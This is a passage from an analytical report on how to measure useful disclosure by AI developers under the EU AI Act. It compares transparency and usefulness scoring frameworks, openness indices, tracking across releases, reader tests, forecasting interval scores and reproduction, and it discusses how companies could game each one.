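The form records total parameters, but the calculation needs the number of active ones. Its architecture description, which has a recommended length of 20 words, may not include that number, so the AI Office might need to request it separately.

A dishonest developer could also choose false figures that agree with one another. To detect this, the AI Office would need evidence such as training logs or cloud bills. An employee could also report the company through the AI Office's whistleblower tool. In an open letter that Uuk describes, the Future Society and other organisations warn that the EU's most demanding rules rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU itself to be able to verify claims about compute and test results.

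### Whether officials can replace public readers

Developers can use the threshold case to argue for less public detail. The AI Office needs an exact compute figure to apply the law, but most of the public doesn't. Google's concern that compute, parameter count and data reveal more in combination is much weaker when only officials bound by confidentiality see them together. A company that would publish a vague answer might give the regulator a precise one, so insisting on publication could mean nobody gets the detail.

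This argument is persuasive for facts that regulators need and competitors could exploit. But it assumes that the regulator asks for the information, understands it and acts on it, and outsiders have few ways to check. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September the Commission declined even to say which versions of the models were available in the EU. Under draft rules, companies in these cases could see the AI Office's file only through outside advisers, according to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026). Researchers and journalists are unlikely to see more than the companies do.

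If the AI Office decided that the invented model was below the threshold, a researcher could not tell from the public documents whether that decision was right. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, so outsiders could see the decision, but not the calculation behind it.

The AI Accountability Lab could find gaps in the training summaries because developers had to publish them. Nobody outside the AI Office could find blank or evasive fields in the confidential form.

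Confidential reporting also does little for people whose questions differ from the regulator's, such as publishers looking for their own work or researchers checking for leaked test questions. The form does not require the information they need, and even if the AI Office obtained it, confidentiality might prevent the office from sharing it.

For compute, at least, a developer could publish only the order of magnitude and give the AI Office the precise figure and method. Outsiders could then spot a serious mistake, such as officials treating a 10²⁶ FLOP model as below 10²⁵, but checking close cases would still require the confidential records.

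## Alternative ways to measure useful disclosure

Most readers cannot demand a confidential form from a developer, so they depend on public documents and on scores that summarize those documents. A score can count the requirements a company has met, but researchers have also published systems that grade usefulness separately, give extra credit for depth, or link every judgement to its evidence.

Other measures would test what people can do after reading a disclosure. Most are ideas suggested by the weaknesses of existing scores, although some have published precedents.

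### Separate grades for transparency and usefulness

The AI Accountability Lab's letter grades for EU training summaries of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models come from a framework that Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz first tried on five documents in January 2026. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) describes the framework, which takes its six dimensions of quality from earlier research on documentation. The transparency score covers clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness. The usefulness score covers accessibility (how easily people can find and navigate the information) and comprehension (whether the intended readers can understand it).

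The framework has 242 questions, each belonging to one dimension. An evaluator gives each answer a mark a of 1 (sufficient), 0.5 (partly sufficient) or 0 (insufficient). Each question also has a weight w from 1 to 25, and the score is

score = 100 × (sum of w × a) ÷ (sum of w)

Both sums leave out questions that don't apply to the model. Four questions cover the list of crawled domains, each with the maximum weight: whether the provider included the list, and whether it is accurate, easy to access, and in a readable format. The question about whether the date of the last update is in the correct format has a weight of 1.

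| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik v3 11B Instruct | SpeakLeash | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% |

Bielik shows why two scores can be better than one. SpeakLeash, the open Polish project behind it, followed the template closely and volunteered some substantive details, such as its use of Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian. But Bielik lost 78 of the 270 usefulness points available to it, and the published percentages and weights imply that these included all 50 points for the domain list. With those 50 points, its usefulness score would have been about 90 per cent. A single combined score would have made this gap harder to see because Bielik's other answers were good.

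Microsoft called its document for Phi-4 a "data summary", but Blankvoort and colleagues were not sure that Microsoft meant it as the legally required one. It left out whole sections. In answer to the form's question about public data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information", which doesn't answer the question and is something any company could write. Most of the document scored very low under the framework, so the framework can detect obvious boilerplate. Yet Phi-4 scored 100 per cent for consistency, because the document contained so few statements that could contradict each other.

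The two grades also differ in later results. The AI Accountability Lab gives Aleph Alpha's Kolibri-1 an A+ for transparency and a C+ for usefulness, while Adobe Firefly gets a C+ for transparency and a B+ for usefulness. All six of the OpenAI summaries graded so far got the same grades, C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness. OpenAI may reuse much of its wording, or the grades may be too coarse to show differences between the summaries.

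According to the paper, the researchers averaged the scores for dimensions and then for sections. The AI Accountability Lab's *Development of a Quality Assessment Framework for the AI Act's Article 53(1)(d)* instead describes adding up all the weighted points, and the published percentages match this method. SmolLM3 beats Bielik on usefulness by 86 to 71 when the points are added, but averaging would put Bielik ahead by about 76 to 70. SmolLM3 scored zero for the usefulness of its synthetic data section, which has few points but would count as much as any other section in an average.

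All but 30 of the 242 questions concern particular fields in the European Commission's template. Evaluators can therefore score every summary in the same way, but a developer gets almost no credit for useful facts that the template doesn't request, such as training compute or train-test overlap. If the Commission revises the template, old and new scores may not be comparable. The researchers also found the template's narrative fields hard to assess consistently because providers answered them in different forms.

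The scoring treated optional fields as mandatory to reward providers that disclosed more than the law requires. A summary can therefore lose points even if it complies with the law.

A provider that doesn't crawl the web should not lose points for failing to name its crawler, so the framework drops such questions. SmolLM3 and Apertus each scored 100 per cent for transparency on crawled data after their developers reported no crawling of their own. This is fair, but a reader could take the score to mean that the developers had described their crawling in detail. Evaluators also generally take answers on trust, so a provider that falsely denied crawling would get full marks until somebody exposed it.

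One researcher scored each summary, and a second then checked the results with the first. They recorded no disagreements. Checking together can catch mistakes, but it gives little evidence of how often two people would agree if they scored the same summary separately. In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, two people scored independently and disagreed on about one decision in ten.

A larger limitation of the usefulness score is that no rightsholders or other intended readers helped validate it, so for now it reflects what researchers think readers could use. Blankvoort and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to involve these readers.

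A developer could earn many of these points with boilerplate. Five questions, worth 10 points each, ask whether the description of crawler behaviour covers captchas, passwords, paywalls, the robots.txt file and other protocols. A paragraph that most of the developer's competitors could also publish would earn all 50 points, as many as two of the four questions about the domain list, without naming any sites. The developer could earn more points by stating the crawler's purpose in simple language, even if the stated purpose was only "to collect training data".

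### Credit for depth and importance

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) rates each topic on three levels instead of giving it a yes-or-no point. "Detailed" means substantive, specific information that a reader can act on, "mentioned" means a superficial or vague statement, and "absent" means the search found nothing relevant.

Their system works almost without human labour:

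1. For each topic, software writes search queries and collects public documents about the model.
2. Three language models separately read the evidence and choose one of the three labels.
3. The majority label decides the result.
4. The software multiplies each result by the topic's weight and adds up the total.

Safety evaluation is worth 25 of the 100 points, critical risks such as cyberattacks are worth 20, and training data is worth 15. The whole process cost less than $3 for 50 models.

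xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic reached about 80 per cent, while smaller providers typically got 40 to 65. The largest losses were for tests of deceptive behaviour, where the 50 models together lost 148 of a possible 200 points. They lost 124 of 200 on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and 116 of 200 on child safety. Some of the models process images, so a test for deception may not have made sense for all of them.

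Mamirov and colleagues also examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. About 65 of the cards covered safety evaluation, often only superficially. An index that checked only for a safety section would have given superficial and more thorough coverage the same credit.

xAI's result shows how much depends on the weights. The company scored 14 out of 100 in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, tied for last place. The two systems covered different models and gathered evidence differently, but they also asked different questions. In the Atlas, training data, hardware, software and energy together have only 20 points. A developer could disclose nothing about any of them and still score 80. This doesn't mean that xAI did so, but it makes the total a poor guide for anyone interested in training.

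Mamirov and colleagues recognise that companies might concentrate on the heavily weighted topics. They argue that the demand for detail, the three-way vote, and comparisons with other companies and earlier releases would limit this. The demand for detail rules out the boilerplate that takes least effort to write, but a company could still describe an easy safety test at length, with exact figures, and leave out the difficult one.

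The vote offers less protection than it seems to. Suppose each language model wrongly accepts an empty answer 20 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, at least two of the three will be wrong only about 10 per cent of the time:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

If all three tend to be misled by the same kind of writing, the figure stays close to 20 per cent. The NeurIPS experiment, in which an AI assistant gave full marks to invented hardware, suggests that shared weaknesses are a real risk. Mamirov and colleagues tested their system on many kinds of model and document, which shows that it can handle different formats but not that its labels match those of a careful human reader.

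### Graded openness with linked evidence

Another group of measures covers what developers release. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) sorts measures of openness into gradients, scores and yes-or-no classifications. One of the scores it describes began with *Opening up ChatGPT* (Liesenfeld, Lopez and Dingemanse, 2023), which graded 15 projects on 13 features. *Rethinking open source generative AI* (Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, 2024) extended the method to 14 features and 46 systems.

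One alternative is to grade each feature of an AI system as open (1 point), partial (0.5) or closed (0). The features cover whether the code, data and weights are released, how the system is documented, and how it is licensed and accessed. Each grade links to public evidence, so readers can check it.

The method was demonstrated on two models whose developers both called them open source. The team behind BloomZ released its training code and described its data in detail. Meta released Llama 2's weights to people who completed a form, and it released the code for running the model but not for training it. Meta also said that it had fine-tuned Llama 2 on more than a million comparisons between answers, but it kept those comparisons private, so nobody outside Meta can examine what the human raters preferred. Because the method grades access separately from description, its grades show that Meta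 described this data without releasing it.

The developers of roughly the bottom third of the 40 text systems shared the weights and little else. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse use the term "open-washing" for companies that benefit from the reputation of open source while withholding other information about their systems. They warn that a classification based on one feature, such as a licence or downloadable weights, is among the easiest to exploit. They also predict that companies will lobby to make the easiest features count most.

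Their own total is harder to exploit, but it can still be exploited. Only three of the 14 features directly concern the training datasets: the pre-training data, the fine-tuning data and a data sheet describing them. A developer that was fully open on the other 11 would score 79 per cent while withholding all three. It would have to release real code and weights, which is much more than boilerplate, but a copyright holder might still learn nothing about the training data.

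The method is also weakest on training data, the subject many readers care about most. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse say their assessment of it only scratches the surface. Even the most open developers mostly described their data instead of sharing it, sometimes because of licensing restrictions.

Public evidence at least lets outsiders challenge mistakes. *MusGO* (2025), which adapts the approach to systems that generate music, lists the ability to inspect and appeal scores among its distinctive features. The MusGO team also surveyed music-technology researchers about which features mattered to them. According to Kalra and Dingemanse (2025), respondents particularly valued code, model weights and documentation. The survey is a better basis for weighting the scores than the designers' own preferences, but musicians whose recordings might be in the training data could rank the features very differently.

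The project is now the European Open Source AI Index, which updates its data continuously and invites contributions. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) explain that many people wanted to compare two models, or list the models that met a few particular conditions, rather than see an enormous table. Readers can make these comparisons and lists only if the index keeps the individual judgements as well as the total.

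The Model Openness Framework uses three classes, Open Model, Open Tooling and Open Science, instead of a numerical total. A developer moves up by releasing more components under open licences. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) reports the view that this is more meaningful than a calculated index, because a developer can see what it must release to reach the next class. As with a yes-or-no indicator, a developer has little reason to release more than its class requires unless it can reach the next one. The classes are also of little use to a company that keeps its weights private.

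### Tracking each disclosure across releases

Totals can hide the loss of a disclosure, as they did when OLMo 3 matched OLMo 2's score and Llama 3.1 beat Llama 2's. Publishing the indicator profile of each release would show what had changed. One simple summary is the share of earlier disclosures that survive:

retention = disclosures in both releases ÷ disclosures in the earlier release

OLMo 3 kept 14 of OLMo 2's 17 credited disclosures, or 82 per cent. Llama 3.1 kept four of Llama 2's six, or 67 per cent, even though its total rose. The formula is a suggestion based on those comparisons and isn't part of the audit.

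Several published projects already have parts of such a system. Mamirov and colleagues plan to track disclosures across model versions. *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency* turns the European summaries into a dataset with one row for each disclosed field, labelled by provider and model. Someone could use it to see whether a company stopped answering a question, without comparing long documents by hand.

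Any tracking system needs a rule for information that a developer doesn't repeat when it updates a model. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, publishes an index that scores components of openness from 0 to 3 and converts the total, at most 18, to a 100-point scale. Its *Openness Index Methodology* counts only disclosures that explicitly concern the new release, but lets the developer declare which components are unchanged. This prevents developers from earning credit for old documents that no longer describe the model. However, a developer can also earn credit with one sentence saying that a component is unchanged, which outsiders may be unable to check.

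A yes-or-no profile would also miss changes in how detailed a disclosure is. When AI21 Labs replaced exact chip counts with a rough total, it kept the point, so the profile would not have shown the change. The record would have to include the wording of each answer as well as the grade. A developer could also avoid an awkward comparison by giving its next model a new family name, so tracking disclosures by company and subject would be safer.

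### Asking readers questions

A reader test would measure what people learn from the documents, rather than assessing the documents themselves as all the measures so far do. As in a test of predictive validity, one group would have the developer's documents and the other would not. Blankvoort and colleagues suggest something similar, that the AI Office hold workshops to test whether particular groups find each field clear and useful. The scoring described here goes beyond their recommendation.

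A publisher might have six questions about GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's summary answers three of them at least in part: which crawler to block, whether ChatGPT conversations went into the training data, and which earlier models generated synthetic data. It doesn't say which Common Crawl snapshot OpenAI used, whether OpenAI has licensing agreements with rightsholders, or whether the publisher's site was among the most heavily crawled. Three out of six is easier to understand than a C+, and OpenAI can see from the unanswered questions what to add.

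Readers should also say how confident they are, because a vague document can mislead people without leaving them confused. If a reader gives a statement a probability p of being true, a standard measure of error is

error = (p − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Someone who has no idea whether it is true would give it a probability of 0.5, for a squared error of 0.25. If a document raises their probability to 0.9, the error falls to 0.01 if the statement is true and rises to 0.81 if it is false. The developer's score would be the average error without the documents minus the average error with them, so misleading documents could make the score negative.

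If an auditor could not get the correct answers from the developer, researchers could still count how often readers say "the document doesn't tell me", but could not detect a convincing falsehood.

It would also take 520 hours, assuming 13 companies, two groups of 20 readers for each company and an hour per reader. Language models could read the documents much faster, but the answers might already be in their training data, and models may correctly interpret passages that would confuse a photographer or someone at a local newspaper.

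A developer that knew the questions in advance could answer those and neglect everything else. That would be reasonable if they were the questions readers most needed answered. Otherwise, the testers could draw each year's questions from a larger private collection and publish those questions after the test. Developers would then have to cover the whole subject, although results from different years would be harder to compare.

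### Narrowing forecasters' estimates

Another idea, for numerical facts, is to measure how much a disclosure narrows the range of an expert's estimate. Epoch AI's confidence levels show how this might work. A disclosure that moved a compute estimate from "speculative" to "confident" would narrow its range from about 2.98 powers of ten to 0.95, or by about two-thirds.

Width alone would reward false precision, since a developer could publish a wrong figure and make everyone's range narrower. A standard rule called the interval score deals with this when the true value is known. For a 90 per cent range, it is

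interval score = width + 20 × distance by which the range misses the true value

A lower score is better, and a range's width and the distance by which it misses the true value are both measured in powers of ten. Suppose the true figure is about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10^25.2. A range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ has a width of 1 and misses by 0.2, so it scores 5. A range from 10^23.7 to 10^26.7 has a width of 3 and includes the true value, so it scores 3. The wider range scores better because it reflects the uncertainty about the true figure.

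The European AI Office can ask for the true compute figures and could, in principle, score forecasters against them. It could not safely publish each result, because anyone who knew a forecaster's estimate and the size of its error could narrow the secret figure to two values, one above the estimate and one below. An average across many companies would reveal much less, but it would not identify the companies whose documents gave readers too little information to make a good estimate.

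Empty prose would do little to raise this score. The best way to game it would be to report a precise figure with a misleading scope, such as a compute figure that covers only pre-training. An auditor who checked only the arithmetic might accept it. The measure would also ignore any disclosure that isn't a number.

### Rebuilding the work

Outsiders could test documentation by trying to repeat what the developer did. Full reproduction is far too expensive for most models, so a practical version of this idea would have several levels:

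- **Recalculate.** Outsiders check whether the published figures agree. This costs almost nothing and would have caught the inconsistent processor-hours in Writer's 2024 report.
- **Rebuild part of the data.** A team follows the stated filtering steps on a sample and compares its size and contents with the developer's description.
- **Train a smaller model.** Researchers use the published recipe with fewer parameters and less data, then see whether the result behaves as the developer reported for a model of that size.
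- **Train the full model.**

The rule C ≈ 6 × N × T gives a rough estimate of the third level's cost. If researchers use a tenth of the parameters and a tenth of the tokens, compute falls to a hundredth. At the same price per operation, IBM's $2 million pre-training run would cost $20,000. A failure would be hard to interpret unless the developer had also published results at the smaller size.

Boilerplate would fail at the second level, because a phrase like "a variety of techniques" doesn't specify anything that someone could run on a dataset. A developer could still publish an excellent recipe for a small research model and say little about the one it sells. Reproduction also depends on legal and commercial freedom as well as candour. A company that had described its licensed data carefully but couldn't share it might fail. Most closed developers would fail at the same level, so the measure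 wouldn't show which of them had disclosed more.

### Detecting vague text automatically

Software can already find some empty statements. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used a free tool to create AI bills of materials for 97,940 models on Hugging Face. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of facts about a model, such as its licence, datasets and limitations. The tool scores each bill's completeness out of 100.

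The average score was 54.3 out of 100. Every model received all 20 points for the required fields, so those points did not help distinguish between models. The section on model documentation, which includes limitations and safety risks, was only 19.5 per cent complete on average. Nearly every file had a description, but only 211 descriptions contained more than placeholder text.

The tool created the files, so a placeholder counted in that last figure may mean that the tool failed to find or copy a description, not that the developer wrote an empty one. Even so, the figure shows how much the number of completed fields can exceed the number of informative ones.

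Detecting a placeholder is much easier than detecting a fluent sentence with no useful information. The language model that separated precise from imprecise climate commitments is a closer precedent for the harder task, and someone could train a similar model on AI disclosures. The "detailed" and "mentioned" labels in the Atlas are meant to capture a related distinction.

Another test, based on the definition of boilerplate, would check whether a statement could be traced to its developer. Software would remove company and product names from the statement, and readers or language models would then guess which of 13 developers wrote it. If they were right about one time in 13, as expected from random guessing, the statement would not distinguish its developer from the others. The phrase "a variety of techniques" would probably fail this test, while a crawling period from March 2013 to May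 2026 would pass.

Like a count of bits, this test would not measure how important a disclosure is. The statement "We did not train on customer data" might fail the test, while the name of the building where the data team works might pass. A company could add such trivial facts, or invent them.

A simpler detector could flag words that leave a question open, such as "some" and "may". The AI Accountability Lab found that Anthropic had given a collection date for only "some data", as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra. Companies could avoid the flag by deleting the flagged words. That might help readers, because "includes personal information" answers a question that "may include personal information" leaves open. But the flag would also tempt careful companies to claim more certainty than they have.

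### How the measures compare

The ratings in this table are rough judgements. "Published" means researchers have applied the method to AI models, "partly published" means some components exist, and "idea" means the design follows from problems with other scores.

| Measure | Status | Cost | Resistance to gaming | Comparability over time | Reader best served |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate transparency and usefulness grades | Published | Moderate: experts answer up to 242 questions per summary | Moderate: finds missing fields but trusts the answers | Good until the template changes | Rightsholders and regulators |
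| Weighted scores for depth | Published | Very low: under $3 for 50 models | Low to moderate: long answers can fool automated readers | Moderate: changes in search results or language models can change scores | People comparing safety documents |
| Graded openness with linked evidence | Published | Moderate: people check each release | Moderate to high: many points require real files | Good if the features stay the same | Researchers and people who build on open models |
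| Indicator profiles across releases | Partly published | Low once the scores exist | Moderate: needs the exact wording to catch diluted answers | High | Journalists and repeat customers |
| Reader tests | Idea, with a published call for workshops | High: hundreds of hours | High if the questions are private and auditors know the answers | Moderate: questions must change | Whichever group sets the questions |
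| Narrower forecasting ranges | Idea | Moderate, plus access to true values | High against vague text, lower against figures with a misleading scope | High for the same quantity | Forecasters and economists |
| Reproduction by outsiders | Idea | From almost nothing to millions of dollars | High if outsiders test the model on sale | Moderate: methods and hardware change | Scientists and auditors |
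| Automatic detection of vague text | Partly published | Very low | Low on its own: invented details can pass | Good if the software stays fixed | Scorers deciding which answers to examine |
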